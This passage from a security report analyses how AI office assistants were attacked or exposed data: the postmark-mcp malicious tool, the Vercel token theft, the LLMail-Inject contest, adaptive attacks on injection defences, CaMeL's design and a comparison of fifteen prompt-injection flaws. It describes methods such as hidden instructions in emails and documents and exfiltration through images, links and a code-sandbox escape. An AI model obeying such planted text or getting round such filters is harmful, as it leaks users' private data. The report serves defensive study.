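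Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, had published the code for its MCP server on GitHub but not on npm, a public library from which developers install software. Somebody else copied the code and published it on npm as "postmark-mcp". Koi Security, which found the problem, counted 15 versions that worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 then added one line that blind-copied every email to the package author's address, which the other recipients could not see.

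Postmark confirmed that the package was an impersonation and that the new version secretly copied emails to an outside server. It said its own service was unaffected. The package's author did not reply when Koi asked for an explanation, but he soon deleted the package from npm. Copies that people had already installed kept working.

The model had no way to detect the theft, because its command named one recipient and the tool reported success. An approval prompt that showed the user the model's command would not have helped either, because the tool added the extra recipient afterwards.

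The package could copy only the email an assistant sent through it, not the inbox or mail sent in other ways. Koi's statement that users were handing over control of their "entire email flow" is therefore too broad. The copied messages could still be valuable, since companies use services like Postmark to send invoices and password resets.

### Why the download figures are weak evidence

Koi estimated that the add-on copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that 20 percent of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that each of these 300 belonged to a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi called this a guess, but it also wrote that all 1,500 weekly downloads were compromised.

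That can't be right, because the earlier versions were harmless. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025 and gives about 1,643 total downloads before the package disappeared. If that total and the weekly figure of 1,500 are both correct, nearly all the downloads came in a single week, and 1,500 was not a steady weekly rate. The total also includes any downloads of the clean versions.

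The number of downloads can also exceed the number of users, because one developer may install a package on several machines and automated systems also download packages, for instance to test or scan them. Suppose that half of the 1,643 downloads were of the malicious version and that 20 percent of those were in use. That would be about 164 installations, close to half of Koi's figure, and some of them would belong to the same organisation. Neither the half nor the 20 percent is based on data.

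The copying also lasted only a short time. Koi published its findings in the same month that the malicious version appeared, although it warns of assistants that copy emails for months.

No victim has come forward, and neither Koi nor Postmark has shown a copied message. But the code was undoubtedly malicious, and anyone who sent email through that version would have sent its author a copy. He very likely received real mail, though the evidence is less direct than Cloudflare's logs. Koi's claim to have found the first malicious MCP server in real use is plausible, but Koi sells software that screens such packages and benefits from the attention.

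### Vercel, April 2026

On 19 April 2026, Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications, reported that a break-in to its internal systems had begun with the compromise of Context.ai, a small AI company whose tool a Vercel employee used (Vercel, 2026). From there the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, then their Vercel account, and read data belonging to Vercel's customers.

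Context.ai had released the tool, AI Office Suite, in June 2025. It let people work on documents, presentations and spreadsheets with agents that could also act in their other applications. It resembled the assistants that Google and Microsoft sell, except that an outside company held the access tokens. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" for the tool's permissions.

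Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon systems in March. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, warned the one customer it believed was affected, and shut the product down. It concluded only in April, after hearing from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens as well. Shutting down a tool doesn't in itself cancel the tokens it has collected, because Google decides whether to accept them. The statement gives no date for their cancellation.

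The security company Trend Micro dates the use of the stolen token to March. It sorted the published claims by how well supported they were and lists the token's use as confirmed, citing both companies.

Vercel's explanation begins with the compromise of Context.ai, while Context.ai points out that Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee grant broad access to a company account. Both explanations can be right. If Maya's employer allows it, she can connect her work mail to any new tool in under a minute, and the employer's data then depends on the security of a company it has never assessed.

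Neither statement explains how a token for an employee's Google data led to control of the whole account. A token normally lets an application use only the services the user has approved. But someone who can read a mailbox can also read login codes and password-reset messages, so broad access to mail may have been enough.

### What Vercel lost

The customer data was in environment variables, settings that a program reads when it runs. They often include passwords and keys for other services. Vercel's customers can mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value later. The attacker read variables that were not marked this way.

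Vercel calls these values "non-sensitive", but the term describes only how it stored them. Its bulletin tells customers to treat any keys, database passwords and tokens among them as exposed and to replace them. It adds that deleting a project is not enough, because a stolen key still works wherever else it is valid.

Vercel first said a "limited subset" of customers was affected and later found a small number of additional accounts, but gave no totals. It also found some compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to the incident. Vercel, GitHub, Microsoft and others checked the software packages Vercel publishes, which many other companies build on, and found no tampering. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026. The confirmed loss is the customers' settings, as the bulletin does not say whether the attacker read or copied the employee's mail and documents.

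The Hacker News (2026) reports that someone using the ShinyHunters name claimed responsibility and offered the stolen data for $2 million, but Trend Micro marks the sale as unverified. Trend Micro also lists a Vercel customer's social media post saying that OpenAI had warned them on 10 April that one of their keys had leaked. If the key came from this theft, the attacker or a buyer had it nine days before Vercel's announcement, but there is only one source for the warning.

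Vercel says the attack on Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations. It published the tool's Google identifier so that administrators at other companies could check whether anyone there had connected it.

### The model was never tricked

In all three cases, the attacker used access that a user or a company had given to software connected to a model. At Salesloft and Context.ai, the stolen tokens let the attackers request data directly from Salesforce or Google without sending the model anything. With postmark-mcp, the model did what its user wanted, and the theft took place in the tool.

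Defences against injection would therefore have made no difference. The tokens would still have been in storage even if the model had never obeyed a stranger's email, and a list of permitted image addresses would not have helped because no answer appeared on anyone's screen. Ordinary security measures are more useful. A company can limit which tools its employees may connect and how much each tool can read. The vendor can store tokens more securely and make them expire sooner, and Salesforce or Google can check where requests come from.

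Accepting tokens only from known internet addresses would have worked well against the Drift thefts. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses, and that they should treat a successful login from anywhere else as suspect. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account from two other addresses. If the account had accepted Drift's token only from Salesloft's addresses, the stolen token would have been useless unless the attacker could also send requests through Drift's own systems. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions.

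The same check would not have stopped ShadowLeak, because the requests came from OpenAI's own servers. Stolen tokens and injected instructions need different defences, even though both can expose the same mailbox.

Narrower permissions would help against both kinds of theft. A website chatbot needs to record a visitor's enquiry, and perhaps to look up a customer, but it's hard to see why it needs to export the text of every support case. If Drift's token had given access to less data, the attacker could have stolen less. Permissions also remain until somebody removes them, so a tool that an employee tried once and forgot may still have access to the whole mailbox.

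### Have criminals used injected text?

Researchers found injection flaws in Slack AI, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT. None of these flaws has a known victim, but criminals may still have tried the method.

Attempts are much easier to count than successes. A security company can scan web pages or incoming mail for text that addresses an AI model, and an assistant's filters can record what they block. But some of that text was written by researchers testing a product, or as a joke or protest. Even text with a clearly criminal purpose shows only that someone tried. Successful attacks are also the ones the filters miss, so a count of blocked messages would not include them.

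Proving a successful theft would require the hostile text, a record of the model acting on it, and a record of data reaching an outsider. In an attack like ShadowLeak, only OpenAI would have both records.

The thefts through Drift, postmark-mcp and Vercel were easier to discover. Cloudflare did not know of the theft until Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August, but it could then date the attacker's queries to the second. The postmark-mcp package was in a public library, so Koi's scanner could compare the version containing the malicious line with the previous one. Investigators are therefore more likely to find a stolen token or a malicious package than an injection, and the known cases may partly reflect that.

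Criminals also have practical reasons to prefer stolen tokens to malicious emails. One break-in at Salesloft gave the attacker access to the records of possibly hundreds of companies, and he could choose when to collect them and what to ask for. EchoLeak would not have let him choose either. But he spent months in Salesloft's systems before the thefts began, while sending an email to thousands of people costs almost nothing. Flaws like ReLeak, which let the planted text start its own searches, make the email much more attractive.

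The stolen data could also make injection easier. Cloudflare expects the Drift attacker to use it to target the affected companies' customers. EchoLeak's email had to cover many subjects, but an attacker with a company's support cases would know the names, products and problems its staff ask about every day.

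## Testing defences on an email assistant: the LLMail-Inject challenge

The researchers who attacked Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT showed that planted instructions can work, but few of them reported how often. A public contest called LLMail-Inject gives a better idea of how well defences hold up against many determined attackers. Microsoft ran it from December 2024 to February 2025 with researchers from ETH Zurich and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. The email assistant was simulated, so nobody's mail was at risk, but the results don't directly measure how well Copilot would have done.

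### The contest

The Microsoft Security Response Center announced the rules in *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024). Each contestant played an attacker who could send one user an email. The user then made an everyday request to the assistant, such as asking for a summary of the latest emails about a project, and a retrieval system fetched messages from a simulated mailbox. The contestant won a level if the model issued a particular tool command that the user had not requested and the defence failed to stop it.

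There were 40 levels, each combining a retrieval scenario, a model and a defence. The models were Phi-3-medium, from Microsoft, and GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to give some instructions priority over others. The contest used five defences:

| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | A classifier looks for injected instructions |
| LLM-as-a-judge | A language model decides whether the text contains an attack |
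| TaskTracker | Software checks whether outside text has changed the model's internal state |
| Spotlighting | Software marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions |
| All combined | One email must get past all four |

If every combination formed a level, there were four retrieval scenarios (40 ÷ (2 × 5) = 4). They differed in how many emails were in the prompt and where the attacker's email appeared among them. In some, the contestant also had to extract data from the user's inbox or write the email so that retrieval would select it.

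The contestants knew which defence they faced, while an attacker on a commercial product may not. But they couldn't read the assistant's replies. The eventual winner complained about this because a real attacker would test on their own accounts first, and the researchers behind EchoLeak and ReLeak were able to do so.

### What the contestants achieved

The challenge drew 370,724 submissions from 621 people in 224 teams, according to MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). Each submission was one attempt at one of the 40 levels, and teams made about 1,655 submissions on average. The winner, who competed alone, and a team from the security company Trend Micro each solved 36 levels, and the next two teams solved 35 each. The Trend Micro team said its experience building injection detectors had helped it early in the contest.

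MSRC's announcement gives no success rates by defence or retrieval scenario, but the winner's total sets a minimum for each. He failed on only four levels, so even if all four had involved the same defence, he would have solved the rest of that defence's levels. The table assumes that the levels covered every combination.

| Levels grouped by | Levels in each group | Fewest the winner can have solved |
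|---|---|---|
| Defence | 8 | 4 |
| Retrieval scenario | 10 | 6 |
| Model | 20 | 16 |

One person therefore got past every defence, including the combination of all four, in at least half of the levels that used it. He also succeeded in most levels of every retrieval scenario, including any in which the retriever had to select the email for it to appear in the prompt.

However, the defences stopped the great majority of submissions, although contestants who kept trying could still get through. No team solved more than 36 levels, so the 224 teams together can have recorded at most 8,064 successes, or 2.2% of all submissions, not counting repeat successes on a level a team had already solved. The true share must be lower, because most teams would have solved far fewer levels than the winner.

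Some levels were much harder than others. The rules allowed the organisers to extend the contest if at least 10% of the levels had fewer than four successful teams by 20 January. The contest continued into February, so there were probably at least four levels that no more than three teams had solved by that date. MSRC does not identify them.

A second round began on 13 March 2025 with two of the original scenarios and stronger defences. The organisers added a blocklist of successful first-round emails and paraphrases of them, cleaned the input, updated the detectors, and rewrote the assistant's standing instructions to discourage it from obeying emails. They later released a dataset of 208,095 unique submissions from 839 participants. The dataset presumably covers both rounds, since it includes more people than entered the first.

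### How a small success rate adds up

A defence that stops 99% of hostile emails sounds strong. Suppose that an attacker sends one email to each of the 400 employees at Maya's company, and that each email has a 1% chance of making the recipient's assistant leak something. (Both numbers are invented.) Each email fails with probability 0.99. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 400 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 400 times, or about 0.018. The chance of at least one success is

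1 − (1 − 0.01)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

The attacker would succeed four times on average, and needs only one success if the leaked item is a password. If retrieval picks up only one email in four, the chance of success per email drops to 0.25%, but the chance of at least one success is still about 63%.

Independence is a strong assumption here. If an attacker sends 400 identical emails, the same filter may well treat them all alike. In the extreme case, there would be a 1% chance that all 400 succeed and a 99% chance that none do. The average would still be four successes, but the attacker would usually get none. The attacker can make the outcomes more independent by varying the wording, which takes very little effort.

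The contest's low success rate per submission is also the wrong figure for this formula, because it includes all the drafts that contestants tried and discarded. A criminal could test drafts on his own account and send victims only the version that worked, which might succeed far more than 1% of the time. Radware reported that the final version of its ShadowLeak email worked every time.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that blocking 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker's job is to find the 1% that get through. He objects to the usual remedy of using more AI to detect attacks, because those detectors are also probabilistic.

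### Filters that detect injected text

Three of the contest's defences try to detect attacks, and two of them do so by examining the text. Prompt Shields, which Microsoft also uses to protect Copilot, is a classifier trained to detect attacks, while LLM-as-a-judge uses a general language model for the same task. An attacker can try to evade both by making a hostile email read like ordinary business mail, as EchoLeak's email did.

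TaskTracker instead examines the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text the model has read. It records them when the user makes a request and again after the model has read the outside text. A linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum, then checks the difference between the two sets for signs that the model has switched to a different task. If Maya asks for a summary and the activations change as though she had asked for an email to be sent, the probe should detect it. Rewording an email doesn't necessarily hide that change, but contestants who knew about TaskTracker could look for wording that did.

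Using several detectors together helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent. If three detectors each missed one attack in ten, for example, only one in 1,000 would get past all three. But an attacker who knows about all three can write an email with all of them in mind, and then the mistakes are no longer independent. The winner of the challenge solved at least four of the eight levels that combined every defence.

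MSRC's announcements cover only the attacks, not how many harmless emails the filters would have blocked. That number matters as much in an office, because a filter that blocked every message would stop every attack but be useless.

### Marking and training

Another approach helps the model tell data from instructions. Spotlighting marks the outside text by putting special delimiters around it, encoding it so that it looks different from the rest of the prompt, or inserting a marker before every token. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model does not lose track of the request.

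Developers can also train the model itself to resist injection. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, two academic defences, train a model on examples of injection so that it learns to keep to its original task. Developers hope that a model trained on a wide range of attacks will also resist new ones.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *The Attacker Moves Second* and found little support for it. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies that would benefit if such defences worked. They attacked 12 published defences, some against injection and some against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model misbehave. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

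Nasr and colleagues attributed the difference to how the defences had been tested. Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of old attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program that has a small computing budget. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, designed and adjusted for each defence. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed hostile texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best to produce the next batch. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

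On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks for testing agents, the benchmark's prepared attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against models defended with Spotlighting or prompt sandwiching. An adaptive search for attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The kinds of attack that worked were not measurably different from those that worked on models without the defences.

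Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They argue that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can beat in 24 hours should not count as secure in the strict sense. Their attackers also had more access to the model than a stranger emailing Maya would. Depending on the test, they could study the model's internal workings or its scores for possible answers, and they could retry as often as they liked. Somebody attacking Copilot sees only its answers, and thousands of failed attempts from one account might attract Microsoft's attention.

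They also tested each defence on its own, whereas Microsoft and Google use several at once. LLMail-Inject partly fills that gap because some of its levels combined all the defences. Filters, marking and training still make an attacker's work harder and slower. But a vendor can't assume that a defence that blocked last year's attacks will block new ones.

### Designs that limit what the text can cause

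Designers can instead accept that a model will sometimes obey hostile text, and build the software to limit the harm. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 authors from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft that proposes patterns for doing this. These patterns deliberately prevent an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks, which the paper describes as a trade-off between usefulness and security.

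Willison had proposed one such design himself in 2023, using two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the software stores the summary under a label. The privileged model can use that label to have the summary displayed without reading it, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches the model that can act on it.

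Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", builds on this idea and fixes a gap in it. The 2025 paper that introduced it uses the example of a user who asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Suppose Maya makes this request, and an attacker who can edit the notes has planted instructions there to have the document sent to himself.

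1. **Planning.** The privileged model reads only Maya's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. **Fetching the notes.** CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags the notes with their source and with a list of who may read them. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
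3. **Extracting the details.** The quarantined model reads the notes and obeys the planted text, returning the attacker's address in place of Bob's. It can't do anything worse, because it has no tools and the plan already exists. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes.
4. **Fetching the document.** The interpreter gets the named document and tags it too.
5. **Checking before sending.** Before the email goes out, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that someone has written for the sending tool. The policy allows only trusted recipients. This address came from notes that other people can edit and is not on Maya's list of known addresses, so CaMeL asks her to approve it or refuses to send.

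Willison's two-model design would have failed at the last step. It protects the choice of actions, and sending an email was the correct action, but the attacker had changed the recipient. The tags close this gap by tracking each piece of data through the program. They also help if the attacker leaves Bob's address alone and changes the document's name to that of a salary sheet, because the policy can then check whether Bob is allowed to read it.

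This would have prevented much of what happened in the earlier cases. When Maya asked about leave, EchoLeak's email could not have determined what Copilot did next, and a policy could have blocked Copilot from putting company data into an outside web address. The same restriction would have hindered Miggo's attack on Gemini, because answering whether the user was free did not require creating a calendar event.

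### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it would not have stopped Reprompt, in which a link supplied the request, or an attack that relied on the victim pasting in a stranger's prompt. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a short critique from a small security company, add that the system does not check the output it shows the user. If a planted instruction ends up in a summary, Maya might follow it herself.

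They also list side channels, where a program's behaviour reveals a secret it never sends. If a program contacts a server once for each unit of a secret number, whoever runs the server can learn the number by counting the requests. ZombieAgent exploited a similar gap in ChatGPT by leaking text through the choice and order of web addresses.

Someone also has to write a policy for each tool and keep it up to date, and a large company may have hundreds of tools. In the paper, the DeepMind team acknowledges this burden and warns that users may tire of approval requests, as they may with Gemini's confirmations. Maya's request shows why this could be a common problem. Bob's address comes from the untrusted notes even when nobody has tampered with them. Unless Bob is already among her known contacts, Maya will get the same approval request whether the address is his or a thief's, and must spot the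 difference herself.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it. Their examples come from teams that respond to security alerts. One rule requires the incident response team's approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL can block the disconnection if approval is missing, but only after the agent has spent time and money on the earlier steps. It also has no natural way to express a rule about the whole task, such as one requiring the agent to close every ticket it opens.

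Their extension maps the possible paths through the plan's program and checks them against the rules before running any tool. When a plan breaks a rule, the checker produces an example of the failure, which the planning model uses to repair the plan. The map can include paths that never occur in practice, so the checker may reject some safe plans. CaMeL's run-time checks are still necessary for facts that become known only then, such as the actual address in Maya's notes.

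### The cost in completed tasks

The restrictions also stop some legitimate work. Maya can't ask CaMeL to do whatever Bob's email requests, because the model that plans the work never sees the email. In other cases the plan is sound, but the policy blocks data that the plan needs.

Estimates of how many tasks an agent can complete with CaMeL vary widely. Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo, though they don't say how many of those tasks the same model would complete without CaMeL. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that, with its policy checks on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks (37.5%) with each of the two models tested. The paper's own agent, Randori, completed roughly twice as many. With the checks off, CaMeL did about as well as Randori, so nearly all of the loss in that test came from the policies, and dividing the work between two models caused little of it.

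The researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own design, Randori, so they had an interest in the result, but their explanation is plausible. Randori also tracks where data comes from, and adds a step called endorsement that lets a program approve particular untrusted data for a particular use. When they removed that step, Randori failed many of the same tasks. Restoring it recovered those tasks but made Randori somewhat less secure, because an approval that lets Bob's address through in an honest case could let a thief's address through in another.

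CaMeL is also slower because it makes more model calls. Tallam and Miller estimate from published GPT-4 response times that the quarantined model could take more than ten seconds to read ten emails one at a time. Using a smaller model for this step, as the DeepMind team suggests, would shorten the wait. A 37.5% completion rate would be a more serious obstacle for an office assistant than a ten-second delay, because people would soon stop using an assistant that refused most of their requests.

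### Why the percentages are hard to compare

Tests of prompt injection produce figures from almost zero to almost 100%, and much of the spread comes from what each test counts.

| Test | Figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, first round | 2.2% at most | Submissions that were a team's first solution of a level |
| Nasr and colleagues, prepared attacks | As low as 1% | AgentDojo's fixed attacks on models with Spotlighting or sandwiching |
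| Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks | Above 95% | Attacks refined by a search against the same two defences |
| Gray Swan | 44% to 81% | Repeats, on other models, of attacks that had already beaten Claude Opus 4.5 |

The last row comes from *Your AI agent can be compromised* by Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests for attacking AI models. Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks from its contest on 13 models. Attacks that had worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which Gray Swan treats as the strongest of the group, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones.

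This finding is useful for company defenders because an attacker who doesn't know which assistant his victims use could develop an email against the strongest model and expect it to work on many others. But the 44% to 81% range doesn't measure the chance that a typical hostile email succeeds, because Gray Swan started with attacks that had already worked, and a contest's failures may outnumber its successes many times over. The range also doesn't show how hard it was to beat Claude Opus 4.5 initially, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

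If a defence lets through 1% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 299 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. Testers could therefore truthfully report either 1% or 95% for the same defence, depending on how many attempts they allow. Nasr and colleagues' figures also differ because their search used each failed attempt to guide later ones.

Tests also differ in their target, which might be a model alone, a model with a filter, or a complete product that asks for confirmation and restricts outgoing addresses. An injection that the model follows counts as a success against a model alone, but it may leak nothing from a complete product. In LLMail-Inject, an email could also fail because retrieval did not select it, whereas many tests put the hostile text straight into the prompt.

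The same questions apply to the injection rates that developers report in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. A reader needs to know how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt them, and which safeguards outside the model were switched on. A developer may report a lower rate than a competitor only because it ran an easier test.

Nasr and colleagues warn that even their figures may not be comparable across the 12 defences, because they followed each original paper's test procedure. Comparisons within one test are safer. Prepared and adaptive attacks on Spotlighting can be compared fairly because the defence and the benchmark stayed the same. Similarly, Gray Swan ran one set of attacks on all 13 models, and the Randori researchers compared CaMeL with and without its policy checks on the same 48 tasks.

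## What the cases share and where they differ

Nineteen cases made public since 2024 are documented in enough detail to compare. Fifteen are demonstrated flaws, one is a malfunction, and three are thefts, though the postmark-mcp theft is very likely rather than proven.

The data security company Rubrik found one of the flaws, ChatMate, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, a repost of a Japanese news report. A victim uploaded an ordinary-looking document to Copilot. Instructions hidden in the document made Copilot break out of the sandbox where it runs code and open a two-way connection to the attacker. The attacker could then type requests, such as one for every document containing a password, and read the answers, while the victim saw only a harmless reply about the document. The sandbox had no internet access, but the machine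 it ran on did, and a fault in Microsoft's cloud software let the attack get from the sandbox to the machine.

The dates in the table are publication dates. The last column gives the time from the researchers' report to the vendor's fix, where both dates are public.

| Case | Entry | Trigger | Within reach | Way out | Evidence | Report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger's Copilot attack, Aug 2024 | Email or document | Using Copilot on it, then a click | Mailbox | Link | Demonstrated | About 5 months |
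| Slack AI, Aug 2024 | Public channel post | Question, then a click | Messages retrieved for the question | Link | Demonstrated | 6 days |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Email | Ordinary use | Conversation and retrieved items | Image, through Teams | Demonstrated | About 5 months |
| Gemini invitations, Aug 2025 | Invitation or email | Ordinary use | Calendar, email subjects, home devices | Address opened on the phone | Demonstrated | Unknown |
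| AgentFlayer, Aug 2025 | Document | Uploading it | Connected Google Drive | Image, on Azure | Demonstrated | Unknown |
| ShadowLeak, Sept 2025 | Email | Ordinary use | Connected Gmail | ChatGPT's browsing tool | Demonstrated | About 7 weeks |
| ZombieAgent, Jan 2026 | Email or file | Ordinary use | Connected Gmail, memory | Choice among fixed addresses | Demonstrated | Nearly 12 weeks |
| Reprompt, Jan 2026 | Link | One click | Consumer Copilot's data | Copilot's web requests | Demonstrated | About 5 months |
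| Miggo's Gemini attack, Jan 2026 | Invitation | Ordinary use | Private meetings | New calendar event | Demonstrated | Unknown |
| CVE-2026-24299, 2026 | Shared document | Using Copilot in it | Whatever Copilot could find | Font in a page preview | Demonstrated | 20 weeks |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Link | One click | Work mail, calendar, files | Image, through Bing | Demonstrated | Unknown |
| ChatMate, Aug 2026 | Document | Uploading it | Work documents, meetings | Code sandbox | Demonstrated | About 2 months |
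| CoSnitch, Aug 2026 | Link | One click | Connected accounts, memory | Copilot's page-fetching tool | Demonstrated | About 8 months |
| ChatGPT message board, Sept 2026 | Pasted prompt, shared chat or custom GPT | Sending a message | Connected Gmail | Internal package service | Demonstrated | Unknown |
| ReLeak, Dec 2026 | Email | Ordinary use | Whatever Copilot could find | Bing, saved files, code sandbox | Demonstrated | 4 to 16 weeks |
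| Confidential emails, Feb 2026 | Software fault | Ordinary use | Labelled emails in two folders | None | Malfunction | 30 days or more |
| Salesloft Drift, Aug 2025 | Stolen tokens | None | Customer records, a few mailboxes | Direct download | Confirmed theft | 12 days from first theft to first cancelled tokens |
| postmark-mcp, Sept 2025 | Malicious update | Sending an email | Each email sent | Hidden copy | Theft very likely | Author deleted it soon after discovery |
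| Vercel, Apr 2026 | Stolen token | None | Staff Google account, customers' settings | Direct download | Confirmed theft | Unknown |

### Patterns in the fifteen flaws

None of the fifteen flaws has a known victim, and none of the three thefts involved an injected instruction.

Planting hostile text took little effort. In seven of the fifteen cases, the attacker only had to send an email or a calendar invitation, and in three more the attacker put the prompt in a link. Getting the assistant to act on the text was often harder. Six flaws required only that the victim use the assistant as usual. In the other nine, the victim had to click a link, open or upload a stranger's document, or bring a stranger's prompt into a chat.

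In at least twelve cases, the hostile text could make the assistant look up data beyond what the user had asked about. Slack AI and EchoLeak were the clear exceptions. ShadowLeak was a borderline case because its user had already asked for a search of the day's mail.

The biggest change over time is where the data left from. All five flaws published up to August 2025 sent it from the user's own device, through a link, an image or an opened web address. Of the ten published since then, two relied only on the user's browser, six used the vendor's servers, Miggo's attack left the data in a calendar event, and ReLeak had routes through both the browser and the vendor's servers. A browser's list of permitted domains and a company's network monitoring would therefore not have stopped most of the later attacks. Vendors had tightened the rules on images by then, which may have pushed researchers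 to other routes, and assistants had gained tools for fetching pages and running code.

Ten of the flaws have dates for both the report and the fix. The time between the two ranges from six days for Slack AI to about eight months for CoSnitch, with a median of roughly four months (using ReLeak's slowest repair). Seven of the ten flaws are Microsoft's, so the figures can't support a ranking of vendors.

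### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, attributes attacks like these to a combination of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker controls, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can be tricked into sending the private data to the attacker. He lists 14 products, including ChatGPT and Slack, in which this happened in tests between April 2023 and February 2025. He advises people who connect tools from different makers to avoid combining all three capabilities, because no single vendor can then fix the vulnerability for them.

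All fifteen flaws fit this account, although two need a broad reading of "externally". Miggo's attack wrote the data into a Google Calendar event, and Check Point's left it on a service inside OpenAI's network. Both fit because the attacker could read the data in those places.

Still, the trifecta's fit with all fifteen cases is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly every office assistant has all three capabilities. It reads mail from strangers, can search the user's files and can show a link. The trifecta would therefore fit products in which nobody has ever found a leak. Researchers also go looking for leaks, so the flaws they publish include a way for data to get out. The trifecta explains why a leak is possible, but it doesn't predict how often leaks will occur or which product will have the next one.

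It also covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Gemini could open a window, and ChatGPT could give harmful advice based on an altered medical history, without any data being stolen.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule for developers. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

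- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work unsupervised. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find another reliable check. Adding "change something" to C makes the rule cover attacks such as the one on the window.

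Meta's example is an agent that manages an inbox. The developer could remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders. Removing B would mean keeping the agent away from real mail, for instance by running it in a test environment, which is no use to Maya. Removing C seems the best choice for her, and the developer could do that by letting the agent send mail only to trusted recipients or only after she approves the draft.

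An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web first, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This would have helped against ShadowLeak. Deep Research could have finished its web research, then read Maya's mail with browsing switched off, so the hostile email could not have made it browse. However, she couldn't have asked it to research a company mentioned in that morning's mail.

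Applied strictly, the rule would have prevented most of the fifteen attacks or put a person in their way. However, a developer could easily have misjudged which properties a product had:

- Slack AI and EchoLeak's version of Copilot appeared only to answer questions, so a developer might have concluded that they lacked C. The answer itself was the way out.
- In Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, the prompt arrived through a link, and the software treated it as the user's own words. The ChatGPT message board relied on a prompt that the victim had pasted in or a custom GPT the victim had chosen. A developer might have counted all of these as trustworthy.
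- Memory carries text from one session into the next. An assistant could read a stranger's document in one session and handle private data in another, and each session would seem to obey the rule. A saved instruction of the kind used in CVE-2026-24299 would then bring the stranger's text into the second session. The rule works here only if the developer counts memory as untrustworthy whenever outside text could have shaped it.

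Willison at first called the rule the best practical advice available for building agents. He then objected, posting as simonw (2025) in an online discussion, that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe even though an agent can do harm without access to anything private. Meta says that a design that follows the rule can still fail, for example if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

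### Cases that neither account covers

The confidential-email fault involved private data but no hostile text and no route for sending the data out. An assistant with only property B, access to private data, could have had the same fault while staying within Meta's limit. Meta says the rule is not sufficient to protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

In the token thefts, the attackers used the tokens without going through a model, so the thefts did not depend on any combination of the assistant's capabilities.

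With postmark-mcp, the rule might even have given false reassurance. A developer whose agent sent mail only to approved recipients would reasonably count C as removed, but the malicious tool then added its own recipient. The rule depends on each tool doing only what its description states, and somebody has to check that separately.

### What the fixes closed

According to Willison, vendors had promptly fixed almost all of the flaws on his 2025 list, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Later fixes have mostly been similar, as far as outsiders can tell. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, then restricted links that came from emails, and later withdrew the package service. Microsoft repaired the page preview in Copilot and the fault beneath its code sandbox.

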